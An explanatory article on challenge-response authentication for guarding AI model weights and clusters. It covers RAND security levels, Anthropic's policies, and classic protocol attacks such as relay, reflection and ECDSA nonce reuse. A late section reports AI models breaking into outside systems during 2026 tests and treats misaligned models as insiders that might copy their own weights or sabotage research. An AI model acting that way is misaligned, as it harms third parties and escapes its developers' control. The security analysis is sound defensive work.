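# Challenge-response authentication for access to AI model weights and training clusters

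## What is being protected, from whom, and what a challenge-response exchange is

Challenge-response authentication checks identity. One party sends a fresh, unpredictable number, and the other computes an answer from it using a secret key, which never leaves its holder. Chip bank cards, phone SIM cards and the keys engineers use to log in to remote servers all work this way. Companies that train large AI models use the same method to decide which people, programs and machines may access a model's trained parameters (its weights) and the clusters of computers that produce and run them.

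### Weights, clusters and what theft changes

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Engineers save copies of the whole list, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report concentrated on weights because they condense everything that goes into a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, and needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND then priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word),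 and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because leading models already took up terabytes in 2024 and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a leaked training technique, which one employee can pass on in conversation.

A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that models need, joined by a fast network. Several accelerators sit together in one server, called a node. A frontier model does not fit on a single chip, so each accelerator holds a slice of the weights in its memory. On an ordinary cluster, whoever controls a node can read or change the slices on it. An intruder can also do harm without copying anything, by planting a backdoor or halting a training run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati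 and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for AI developers facing the most capable states, therefore covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

Most users have no direct access to model weights or training clusters. They reach a model through a web page or a programming interface (API), while the model runs on the developer's servers and users see only what it returns. The developer can filter the traffic, keep records and close accounts. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous answers in real time. It also describes fixing new jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past the safeguards, within days to weeks of their discovery.

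A thief can run stolen weights on their own machines, outside the developer's control, and retrain the model to drop its refusals, which Anthropic thought would probably be easy. Anthropic's main worry in 2025 was that models would help with biological and similar weapons. Its experts thought this would take long projects and many exchanges with the model, which unlimited private access suits well. A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

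The two harms overlap somewhat. RAND also listed model extraction and distillation among the ways to steal a model. In distillation, the attacker trains a copy on the answers the original gives through its ordinary interface, so guarding the weights file does not stop a paying customer from doing it.

### Four routes to one checkpoint

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to read a stored checkpoint on a cluster node, perhaps to find out why a model got worse halfway through training. She opens a session on the node from her laptop and starts a program that requests the file from a storage service. The file is encrypted, so the program also needs a decryption key from a key management service, a server that guards such keys. The node's accelerators then load the decrypted numbers. The disks and chips sit in a building to which technicians, cleaners and delivery drivers may have some access.

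An attacker who wants the same checkpoint can come in at any of four places:

- A person logs in. The attacker obtains the engineer's credentials, or is the engineer.
- A program reads the file. Jobs on a cluster run day and night with nobody at a keyboard, so each needs a credential of its own, and malicious code that gets hold of one can make the same requests as a legitimate job.
- A chip joins the cluster. Accelerators pass slices of the model to one another, and a machine that the others accept as a genuine node receives its share although no person has logged in to it.
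- Someone physically holds the hardware. With a disk on a workbench, or a probe on a running server, the attacker has no login server to get past. Only encryption and whatever the chip itself enforces are left.

Logins and file requests are forms of networked operator access, in which a person or program authenticates over a network to a server that grants or refuses entry. The chip and the disk need hardware-rooted access, in which keys and checks built into the silicon control access. The checkpoint needs both, because a strong defence on one route does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. RAND gave the example of a system that is comprehensively secure except for a second, less protected copy of the weights, which a thief would take instead.

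RAND's own catalogue is more detailed. It listed 38 attack techniques in nine categories, three of which directly concern access control. Attackers can take over valid credentials by tricking staff, cracking passwords or finding exposed keys. They can undermine the access control system itself, for instance through a flaw in its cryptography. Or they can bypass it through a misconfigured server or a forgotten login method. A better login protocol helps most against credential theft and hardly at all against a forgotten login method.

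### The exchange

A signature scheme starts from a pair of keys that a program generates together. The private key stays with its owner. The public key can go to anyone, because working back from it to the private key would take more computing than anybody has today. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message *m* and the private key *sk*:

s = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if *s* was made from the message *m* with the matching private key. Someone who has seen the owner sign a million messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one.

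The party that must show who it is is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Before the first login, an administrator puts the prover's public key on the verifier's list. After that, each login takes three steps:

1. The verifier draws a random number *N* and sends it to the prover. This is the nonce, a number used once. With 32 random bytes there are 2^256 possible values, so the same one will in practice never come up twice.
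2. The prover computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *N*) and returns *s*.
3. The verifier runs Verify(*pk*, *N*, *s*), using the public key on its list and the nonce it has just sent. If the result is "true" it admits the prover, and it never accepts that nonce again.

An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange cannot use the recording to gain access later. On the next attempt, the verifier sends a new nonce, *N*′, and the recorded signature, which was made over *N*, fails the check. The eavesdropper cannot sign *N*′ without the private key. Protocols used in practice sign more than the nonce, because a signature over a random number alone doesn't show which server requested it or what it was meant to authorize.

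With a password, the user sends the same secret at every login, and the server compares it with its record. A fake login page or malware on the real server can collect it. Well-designed servers store passwords only in scrambled form, but a thief who copies that database can keep testing guesses against it until one matches. In the signature exchange, the user never sends the private key, and the verifier stores only public keys, which can't be used to log in. Some challenge-response systems, including SIM cards, use a single secret key that both sides hold. A recorded answer can't be reused in these systems either, but a thief who steals the verifier's copy of the key can impersonate the user.

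A correct answer shows only that the right private key was just used. The key may be on a stolen device, or malware on the laptop may wait for the check to pass and then use the open session. The engineer may also be working for someone else, in which case her signature is still valid. How much each risk matters depends on the attacker.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories by what an operation has to spend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect training techniques, uses the same definitions.

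| Category | People, time and budget per operation | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack infrastructure | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
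| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a valuable target should not count on being overlooked.

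Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five categories. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" the operations in OC3. The claims are weaker at higher levels, where an SL4 system should stop most standard operations by leading states and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. RAND also drew up a benchmark list of measures for each level, with methods of proving identity that become stricter from level to level. SL1 includes multi-factor login. SL2 adds hardware security keys, small devices that hold a private key and sign login challenges, for sensitive interactions with the weights. SL3 adds approval by several people, and SL4 adds confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights shielded from the rest of the machine while it works on them. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible.

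The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND warned that its estimates were probably too low, because the most advanced attacks seldom become public.

RAND scored techniques rather than sorting its attackers by the four routes, so matching attackers to routes is approximate. Attackers at every level can use stolen logins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had experts rate attacks on training techniques. The experts judged exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and tricking employees feasible even for OC1, and gave attacks through shared software packages high scores at every level. These ratings put the login and the program within reach of amateurs. The experts rated tampering with the hardware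 supply chain, which is one way to get a bad chip into a cluster, much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

An OC3 gang has the same remote routes as an amateur, but more patience and better tools. An OC3 insider starts with a valid login and perhaps a badge for the building. Attackers at OC4 and above can use all four routes, because the definition includes state backing and people trained for physical operations. Some physical attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, though someone has to plug it in.

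### What Anthropic's rules cover

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are unrelated to RAND's numbering. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The security half of the standard aimed for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, "basic" insiders, and state-sponsored programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and any insider who is either "sophisticated" or compromised by a state. Anthropic left out the states and state-level groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they can already do.

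A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, however little they know about hacking. A basic insider has neither. The engineer reading her checkpoint is therefore a sophisticated insider, and the ASL-3 standard did not commit to stopping her if she tried to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover her, since its example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. The ASL-3 exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, the rules had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

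The company did more than the standard required, since employees already needed a second person's approval to reach the weights. For the attackers in scope, the routes that matter are mostly the first two, the login and the program. Anthropic modelled six lines of attack. Four were employee devices, compromised suppliers, internet-facing cloud systems and attackers who widen a limited foothold. A fifth was getting the data out. The only physical one dealt with offices, where an intruder might steal a laptop, plant a listening device or coerce an employee.

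Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, while the stricter demands are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For automated research, it adds that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should not gain significant power to cause a catastrophe. The recommendations therefore cover both insiders and well-funded states, but they are not binding. Anthropic does not commit to following them alone, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on.

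Some of the practical work goes further than the commitments. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests in summer 2026, Anthropic said it was cutting the number of human and automated accounts that can reach weights or customer data, and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Having fewer accounts leaves fewer keys to steal, for both human logins and programs. Anthropic also expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the outside were feasible within a year or two. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had prototyped its main workflows under such conditions and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had put off the physical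 security work.

### The SL5 draft, and models as insiders

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues plans for a stronger attacker than Anthropic's standard covers. This is RAND's OC5 category, in which about 1,000 experts work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with people from the leading AI companies and wants developers to have the option of security against such an attacker by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

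This adversary can use all four routes at once, so the engineer's access is much more restricted. She can no longer connect from an ordinary laptop, because the network holding the checkpoint has no outside connection. She works in a facility built to American standards for handling classified intelligence. Programs that access the weights must be tested and signed, and they run only inside a "weight enclave", a smaller isolated zone within a single building. Accelerators there need their own identity and protected keys, built in at manufacture. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is the last defense if everything else fails. The paper leaves open whether a private company could vet its staff well enough for this without the government's help.

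Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised AI models as insiders, since such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. This threat is absent from RAND's five categories, which describe operations run by people. Anthropic also uses "insiders" for both humans and AI systems. A model would most naturally take the program route. A coding agent that launches training jobs needs working credentials, so its signature on a request for the checkpoint would be genuine and the verifier would accept it. The 2026 test incidents make this threat less remote, although the models broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic attributed those incidents partly to failures of its own security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Thiergart and colleagues expect much of the defence against states to work against a disloyal model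 too, but version 0.1 of their draft has no measures designed for one.

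## How nonces and signatures stop replay and impersonation, and how they fail

If an engineer signs only a random number, her signature does not show that she meant to log in to the storage service, or that she meant to read a checkpoint. Attackers can exploit both gaps without breaking any cryptography.

### What the verifier should be able to conclude

In a sound protocol, the verifier accepts a request only if the named prover answered this challenge, for this verifier and this purpose, during this login. The verifier also accepts each answer only once.

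Researchers split this goal into parts to check them separately. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, build on a widely used ranking of authentication guarantees by computer scientist Gavin Lowe. In the table, V is the verifier, P is the prover, and a run is one execution of the protocol. Each row includes the guarantees of the rows above it.

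| Property | What V can conclude after a run that seems to be with P | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | P has run the protocol at some time, with somebody | Pass on an answer that P gave to a different verifier |
| Weak agreement | P has run it with V | Change P's request to read a log into a request to read a checkpoint |
| Non-injective agreement | P and V agree on the data they exchanged | Use one recorded answer many times |
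| Injective agreement | Each of V's runs matches a separate run by P | Use an answer collected in advance |
| Recent injective agreement | P answered while V's run was under way | None of the above |

Wilson and colleagues showed formally that unpredictable nonces that never repeat give both the one-to-one match and the recency. They also argue that the strongest property is not always the right one to require. A public website proves its identity to visitors it knows nothing about, so it cannot agree with them on who they are, and a tool that requires this agreement will report attacks that don't matter. Access to weights does call for the strongest property, because the engineer has to know which server she is answering.

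### The attacker on the network

Most analysis of challenge-response protocols assumes the attacker from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). This attacker can obtain every message on the network, and can block, alter, replay or invent messages. The attacker is also a legitimate user, so other people may start conversations with them in good faith. But the model treats the cryptography as perfect, so nobody can decrypt a message or forge a signature without the right key, or guess a nonce.

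Dolev and Yao give an example of what such an attacker can do. Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it with both their names attached, unencrypted. Bob's program should reply with the same secret, encrypted with Alice's key. An attacker intercepts the message, replaces Alice's name with their own and forwards it. Bob's program then encrypts the secret with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read it. Encrypting the sender's name along with the secret fixes this, but Dolev and Yao found that adding a second layer of encryption to the repaired protocol made it breakable again.

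Assuming that the attacker is a legitimate user makes sense for an AI company. RAND's OC3 category includes insiders, and an outsider who has taken over one internal server can also send messages under a valid identity.

Proofs in this model cover only logins that finish, because an attacker who can block messages can always stop one from finishing. They also don't cover theft or coercion. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, told him in 1997 never to forget "Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson considers these irrelevant to protocol design. That is fair, but the stronger attackers RAND describes can use all three.

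### Three sources of freshness

The first electronic car keys sent the same secret code every time, so a thief could record the signal once and open the car at any time. To prevent this, each message has to contain something that changes and that the verifier can check. *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone), a standard textbook from the 1990s, compares random numbers, counters and timestamps for this purpose.

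| Source | Messages to prove one party's identity | What the parties must store | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonce | Two: challenge and answer | The verifier keeps each challenge until the answer arrives | The verifier's random number generator |
| Counter | One | Both keep the last value used, for every partner, permanently | That stored values survive crashes and nobody resets them |
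| Timestamp | One | The verifier keeps the timestamps it has accepted recently | Both clocks, and whatever sets them |

Counters suit small, closed groups. If ten thousand machines all talked to one another, each would have to keep 9,999 counters synchronized, and restoring a machine from backup would bring back old values. The receiver also cannot tell from a counter that an attacker held a message back for an hour, because the message still carries the next number due.

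Using timestamps instead of nonces saves a message and needs little memory. A verifier that accepts messages up to 20 seconds old and handles a million logins a day needs to remember only about 230 recent timestamps to reject repeats. But the clocks then become part of the security system, as *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994) points out. If an engineer's laptop runs an hour fast, a request she signs at two o'clock is stamped three o'clock. An attacker who records it can send it at three, when the verifier will accept it as current.

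A laptop that sets its clock from a time server must be able to tell a fresh reply from an old one, and it can't use timestamps for that. Abadi and Needham describe an attack on a laptop that numbers its requests 1, 2, 3 instead of sending random values. An attacker asks the server for the time today, using a number the laptop will reach next week, and saves the reply. Next week the attacker answers the laptop's request with the saved reply, and the laptop sets its clock back by a week. So even a unique challenge can be unsafe if it is predictable, unless encryption or something similar prevents an attacker from getting the reply early.

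Random nonces have the fewest dependencies, because the verifier relies only on numbers it generated itself. They require one extra message and a little temporary memory, which is worthwhile for access to something as valuable as model weights. A short time limit on responses is still useful, because it restricts how long an attacker can delay one.

Issuing a separate challenge for every exchange can be awkward when thousands of machines have to report their state. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025), a draft internet standard, proposes a central service that distributes markers to all participants. Each new marker starts a period, or epoch, that the recipients share, so they can judge freshness without clocks of their own, but they have to trust the service. Within one epoch, the marker alone does not distinguish a new message from a repeated one.

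### How long a nonce has to be

A random number can repeat by accident. With *b* random bits there are M = 2^*b* possible values, and any two challenges match with probability 1/M. Among *n* challenges there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about *n*²/2M. The probability of at least one match is roughly

P(repeat) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*²/2M)

Take a verifier that handles one million logins a day for ten years, or *n* = 3.65 billion.

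With 32-bit nonces, M is about 4.3 billion, and the formula gives about 1.6 billion matching pairs over the ten years. The chance of a repeat passes one half after about 77,000 logins, less than two hours into the first day. With 128-bit nonces, M is about 3.4 × 10^38, and the chance of any repeat in the ten years is about 2 × 10^−20.

A repeated challenge helps an attacker only if they have recorded an answer to it signed with the key of the account they want to impersonate. If the attacker has recorded *r* answers from one key, and there are M possible challenges, the chance that the next challenge matches a recorded one is about *r*/M, as long as *r* is much smaller than M. Suppose the million daily logins come evenly from 1,000 keys, and the attacker has recorded all of them for ten years. With 32-bit nonces, each key has answered 3.65 million challenges, and a new challenge matches one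 of them about once in 1,200 tries, so the attacker can keep reconnecting until one does. If a single automated account made all the logins, the attacker would already have recorded answers to more than half of all possible challenges.

For 128-bit nonces, even against that single busy account, the chance is about 10^−29 per attempt. An attacker making a million attempts a second would need an average of about 3 × 10^15 years. The verifier therefore only has to delete each challenge after one use. It doesn't need a list of every nonce it has ever used, which would take up about 58 gigabytes by the end. Microsoft's toolkit for AI agents uses a 16-byte (128-bit) freshness nonce, according to Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment*.

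This arithmetic holds only if the random numbers are unpredictable. A generator that starts from a guessable value produces guessable nonces, even if they are 128 bits long. An attacker who can predict next week's challenge can pose as the verifier today, get the signed answer and save it to use next week.

### A valid signature for the wrong server

Suppose the nonces are long and unpredictable, and the engineer's laptop signs exactly what it receives, Sign(*sk*, *N*). She uses the same key for the storage service and for an internal wiki, and an attacker has taken over the wiki's server. When she next logs in to the wiki:

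1. The attacker contacts the storage service and claims to be the engineer.
2. The storage service sends the challenge *N*.
3. The wiki server sends her laptop *N* as if it were the wiki's own challenge.
4. Her laptop returns Sign(*sk*, *N*).
5. The attacker forwards this signature to the storage service, which verifies it and admits the attacker.

*N* is fresh and nothing in this exchange is forged, but the engineer's laptop was answering the wiki. This is a relay, which the aliveness property in the table does not rule out. Menezes and colleagues compare it to a weak chess player who plays two grandmasters by post at the same time, white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other. This guarantees the weak player two draws, or a win and a loss.

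The attack is worse if the engineer also uses her key to sign approvals. Instead of a random number, a dishonest verifier can send bytes that encode an approval, such as permission to copy a checkpoint, and the laptop will sign them as a login challenge. Menezes and colleagues describe a similar attack on RSA, in which a login answer doubles as a signature on a document that the key's owner has never seen. They recommend a separate key for each purpose, and they have the prover mix its own random number into every answer so that the verifier never fully controls what the prover signs.

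### The reflection attack

A relay attack works only while the real prover is online. When two machines authenticate each other with the same shared key, an attacker may be able to get the answer from the verifier instead.

Suppose servers A and B share a secret key K. Either may challenge the other, and the correct response to a challenge *N* is a message authentication code, MAC(K, *N*), a short value that nobody can compute without K. An attacker who doesn't know K wants B to believe that it is talking to A.

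1. The attacker connects to B and claims to be A.
2. B sends the challenge *N*.
3. The attacker opens a second connection to B, again as A, and asks B to prove its identity by answering *N*.
4. B returns MAC(K, *N*) on the second connection.
5. The attacker sends MAC(K, *N*) back on the first connection, and B accepts it.

B has answered its own challenge and A never took part, so not even aliveness holds. One remedy is to include the direction in the answer, as in MAC(K, "A answering B", *N*), which B would never compute. Another is to use a different key for each direction. In Needham and Michael Schroeder's early protocol, the reply to a challenge *N* contained *N* + 1, and Abadi and Needham explain that this served only to make the answer look different from the question. Signatures resist the basic attack without these measures, because B's signature fails the check against A's public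 key.

The same mistake appeared more recently in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Two machines can use TLS with a secret key they agreed on in advance, known as a pre-shared key. In *Selfie* (2019), Drucker and Gueron described a reflection attack on this mode. When a machine that both opens and accepts connections tries to reach its partner, the attacker redirects the connection back to the same machine. The machine then completes the exchange with itself and mistakes itself for its partner. Drucker and Gueron traced the flaw to TLS not requiring every message to identify the client and the server.

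*Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (Housley et al., 2022) states that external pre-shared keys are secure only if exactly one client and one server know each key and never swap roles. Cluster machines that connect to one another in both directions break this rule if they use one key for both, and sharing a single key across the whole cluster breaks it much more thoroughly.

### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

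In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published a protocol in which two parties use public keys to identify each other. Seventeen years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how one user could impersonate another.

The two parties prove themselves by decrypting rather than by signing. Write Enc(B: …) for data encrypted with B's public key, which only B can read. Let *N*₁ be a random number from A and *N*₂ one from B. If both already have each other's public keys, three messages are enough:

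1. A → B: Enc(B: *N*₁, A)
2. B → A: Enc(A: *N*₁, *N*₂)
3. A → B: Enc(B: *N*₂)

Only B could have read *N*₁, so the reply convinces A that B is there. Only A could have read *N*₂, so the third message convinces B that A is there. Both inferences are sound, but what they establish is limited.

Let A be the engineer's laptop, B the storage service, and I a server run by a dishonest colleague. The engineer has a normal reason to connect to I.

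1. A → I: Enc(I: *N*₁, A). She starts an ordinary login to the colleague's server.
2. I → B: Enc(B: *N*₁, A). The colleague decrypts her message, encrypts the same contents for the storage service and sends them on, posing as her.
3. B → I: Enc(A: *N*₁, *N*₂). The storage service replies to "A". The colleague intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. I → A: Enc(A: *N*₁, *N*₂). The colleague forwards it unchanged. Her laptop finds the *N*₁ it sent and takes this for the reply it is waiting for.
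5. A → I: Enc(I: *N*₂). Her laptop decrypts *N*₂ and returns it, encrypted for the colleague's server.
6. I → B: Enc(B: *N*₂). The colleague passes *N*₂ to the storage service, which concludes that it is talking to the engineer.

The engineer's laptop did the one decryption the colleague couldn't do, so the colleague now knows both random numbers. Some designs treated these numbers as shared secrets that could authenticate later messages. Lowe's example was a bank that accepts a forged order to transfer £1,000.

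The repair is for B to include its own name in its reply, which becomes Enc(A: B, *N*₁, *N*₂). When the colleague forwards this in step 4, the engineer's laptop stops because the name in the message is the storage service's, not the colleague's. The colleague can't change the name without decrypting the message, and can't build a replacement without knowing *N*₂.

Not everyone accepted that the original protocol was broken, and Paulson, who knew Needham, reports that Needham was "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper assumed an attacker who controlled the network, but its protocol was meant for parties who chose to communicate securely. Lowe's attack starts with the engineer talking to a dishonest user, which the paper had ruled out. Paulson concludes that the protocol meets its own stated aims but fails under the assumptions that are standard now. Those modern assumptions are the right ones for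 an AI company, since a single compromised account can put a dishonest user on the network.

### What the signed message has to contain

Abadi and Needham recommended in 1994 that a message should include the names of the parties whenever its meaning depends on them. Lowe presented his repair as a case of that rule. Applied to access control, the attacks above lead to a fuller one. A signed answer should include the verifier's nonce and also identify:

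- **The verifier.** Otherwise a server that the prover trusts for one thing can pass the answer to another server, as the wiki and the dishonest colleague did.
- **The session.** Protocols usually identify it by a hash, a short fingerprint, of the messages that set up the encrypted connection. An attacker in the middle who sets up separate connections to the two sides gets two different fingerprints.
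- **The role of each party.** Without it, an answer can travel back to the machine that asked the question.
- **The action.** A signature for a login should not also work as an approval to export a file, and an approval for one file should not cover another.

The result is something like

*s* = Sign(*sk*, purpose, prover, verifier, session, *N*, action)

The verifier rebuilds this message from its own trusted data, rather than from what the other side sent, and checks the signature against it. If a program simply joins the fields, "node1" followed by "23" gives the same bytes as "node12" followed by "3". Fixed lengths or length markers prevent this. Paulson harshly criticizes published attacks that depend on confusing fields of obviously different sizes. He is right that fixed-width fields rule out many of these attacks, but names and actions vary in length.

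The same rule applies when a central server checks the answers, as in companies with one login service for everything. Abadi and Needham examined a protocol by Woo and Lam in which B cannot check answers itself and sends them to a server S. The attacker C, a legitimate user, opens two logins at B, one as A and one as C, and B sends a challenge for each. C encrypts the challenge meant for A under C's own key and returns the result on both logins. B forwards both answers to S. S decrypts the answer from the A login with A's key and gets garbage, then decrypts the answer from the C login with C's key and recovers A's challenge. S sends both results back without names, so B sees A's challenge returned and admits C as A. S can prevent this by adding A's name to its reply.

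The tools engineers use often provide this binding automatically. Security keys, for example, include the site's web address in what they sign.

Binding can't stop an attacker from forwarding messages unchanged. If the engineer really is logging in to the storage service, an attacker who does this has only acted as a piece of cable, as Menezes and colleagues put it. The danger is that the attacker could take over the connection after the engineer has logged in. To prevent that, the login has to produce an encryption key for the rest of the session that only the engineer and the service know.

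### Shared keys and public keys after a break-in

The attacks so far assumed that nobody had stolen a key from the verifier. Preneel points out in *Entity authentication and key establishment* that a verifier needs the secret keys themselves to check shared-key answers. What a thief gets therefore depends on both the design and how far the break-in goes.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Shared keys | Public keys |
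|---|---|---|
| Can read its files | Can impersonate every user on the list, wherever the same keys work | Learns who has access, but cannot answer a challenge |
| Can change its files | The same, and can add users | Can add a public key of their own and log in with it |
| Controls it completely | Can admit anyone there, and can use the stolen keys elsewhere | Can admit anyone there, but cannot reuse answers elsewhere if they name the verifier |

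A list of public keys still needs protection against tampering. This is easier to provide than secrecy, because break-ins, backups and misconfigured servers let someone read a file much more often than they let someone change it unnoticed.

The number of shared keys also grows quickly with the size of the cluster. If each pair among 10,000 machines needs its own key, the cluster needs 49,995,000 keys, compared with 10,000 key pairs for signatures. Large systems that use shared keys usually avoid this by giving each machine one key that it shares with a central server, which then helps machines authenticate each other. Kerberos, the login system common in company networks, works this way. The design requires fewer keys, but a thief who copies the central server's database can impersonate everyone. Public-key systems also have a central certificate authority, which signs statements about who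 owns each key. A thief with its signing key could issue false certificates, but the authority never holds users' private keys.

A signature that covers an action can also prove to an outsider which engineer took it, as long as her key was safe. A log of MACs cannot prove this, because either holder of the shared key could have computed them. Shared keys are fast and simple, however, and Housley and colleagues point out that they resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break the signature schemes in common use, though newer ones are designed to withstand it.

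### The secret random number in an ECDSA signature

An attacker who steals the verifier's public keys can't use them to impersonate the prover, but the prover's signatures can still leak the private key. In the widely used Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), signatures leak the whole key if the signer mishandles a random number. Cryptographers also call this number a nonce, but the signer must keep it secret, unlike the verifier's challenge, which is public.

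ECDSA uses a public point G on a curve. Adding G to itself *k* times gives a new point, *k*G, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from *k*G to *k* on an ordinary computer. Arithmetic on the other numbers is done modulo a large prime *q*, meaning that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. The private key is a number *d* and the public key is the point *d*G. To sign a message whose hash, read as a number, is *z*, the signer:

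1. picks a secret random number *k* between 1 and *q* − 1;
2. computes *k*G and takes its horizontal coordinate modulo *q*, which gives *r*;
3. computes *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* modulo *q*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). An observer knows *r*, *s* and *z*, which gives one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*. Each new signature adds one equation and one more unknown, so the observer always has one more unknown than equations.

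If the signer uses the same *k* for two different messages, *r* is the same both times and the observer has

*s*₁*k* = *z*₁ + *rd*
*s*₂*k* = *z*₂ + *rd*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *d*, which leaves

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

and putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*

For example, take *q* = 97, *d* = 25 and *k* = 10, and set *r* = 33 directly, since this example has no real curve. Messages with hashes 40 and 71 give *s*₁ = 38 and *s*₂ = 12. Working modulo 97, an observer computes *k* = (40 − 71)/(38 − 12) = 66/26 = 10, because 26 × 10 = 260 leaves a remainder of 66. Then *d* = (38 × 10 − 40)/33 = 49/33 = 25, because 33 × 25 = 825 leaves a remainder of 49.

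Anyone who collects the signatures can see the repeated *r*, so an attacker knows when to try this. Each challenge-response login gives the server another signature on a different message. Binding doesn't help, because both messages can be correct.

With a good generator and a 256-bit *q*, repeats of *k* are as unlikely as the collision formula suggests. Repeats can come from bad generators, or from two copies of a virtual machine that start from the same saved state and then draw the same "random" numbers. Even without a repeat, anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute *d* from it, and a slight bias in *k* over many signatures can be enough. Many programs now compute *k* from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random, so a different message gives a different *k*, and signing the same message twice just produces the same signature. Ed25519, the scheme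 in Microsoft's toolkit for AI agents, has this safeguard built in.

### What Tamarin and ProVerif can prove

People checked Needham and Schroeder's protocol for years without seeing Lowe's attack, and it had passed a check in a formal logic designed for the purpose. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe used a program called FDR to search the possible message sequences in a small system. The search found the attack on the original protocol and found none on the repaired version. Lowe also proved that if the small system was safe, a system of any size was safe too.

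Tamarin and ProVerif are two later tools that do not need a separate proof of that kind, because they can handle any number of users and simultaneous sessions directly. The analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules, and the tool usually supplies Dolev and Yao's attacker. The analyst also writes down the property to prove. Wilson and colleagues express injective agreement in terms of two events, roughly as follows:

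If Commit(V, P, *x*) occurs, then Running(P, V, *x*) has occurred, and no other Commit has the same *x*.

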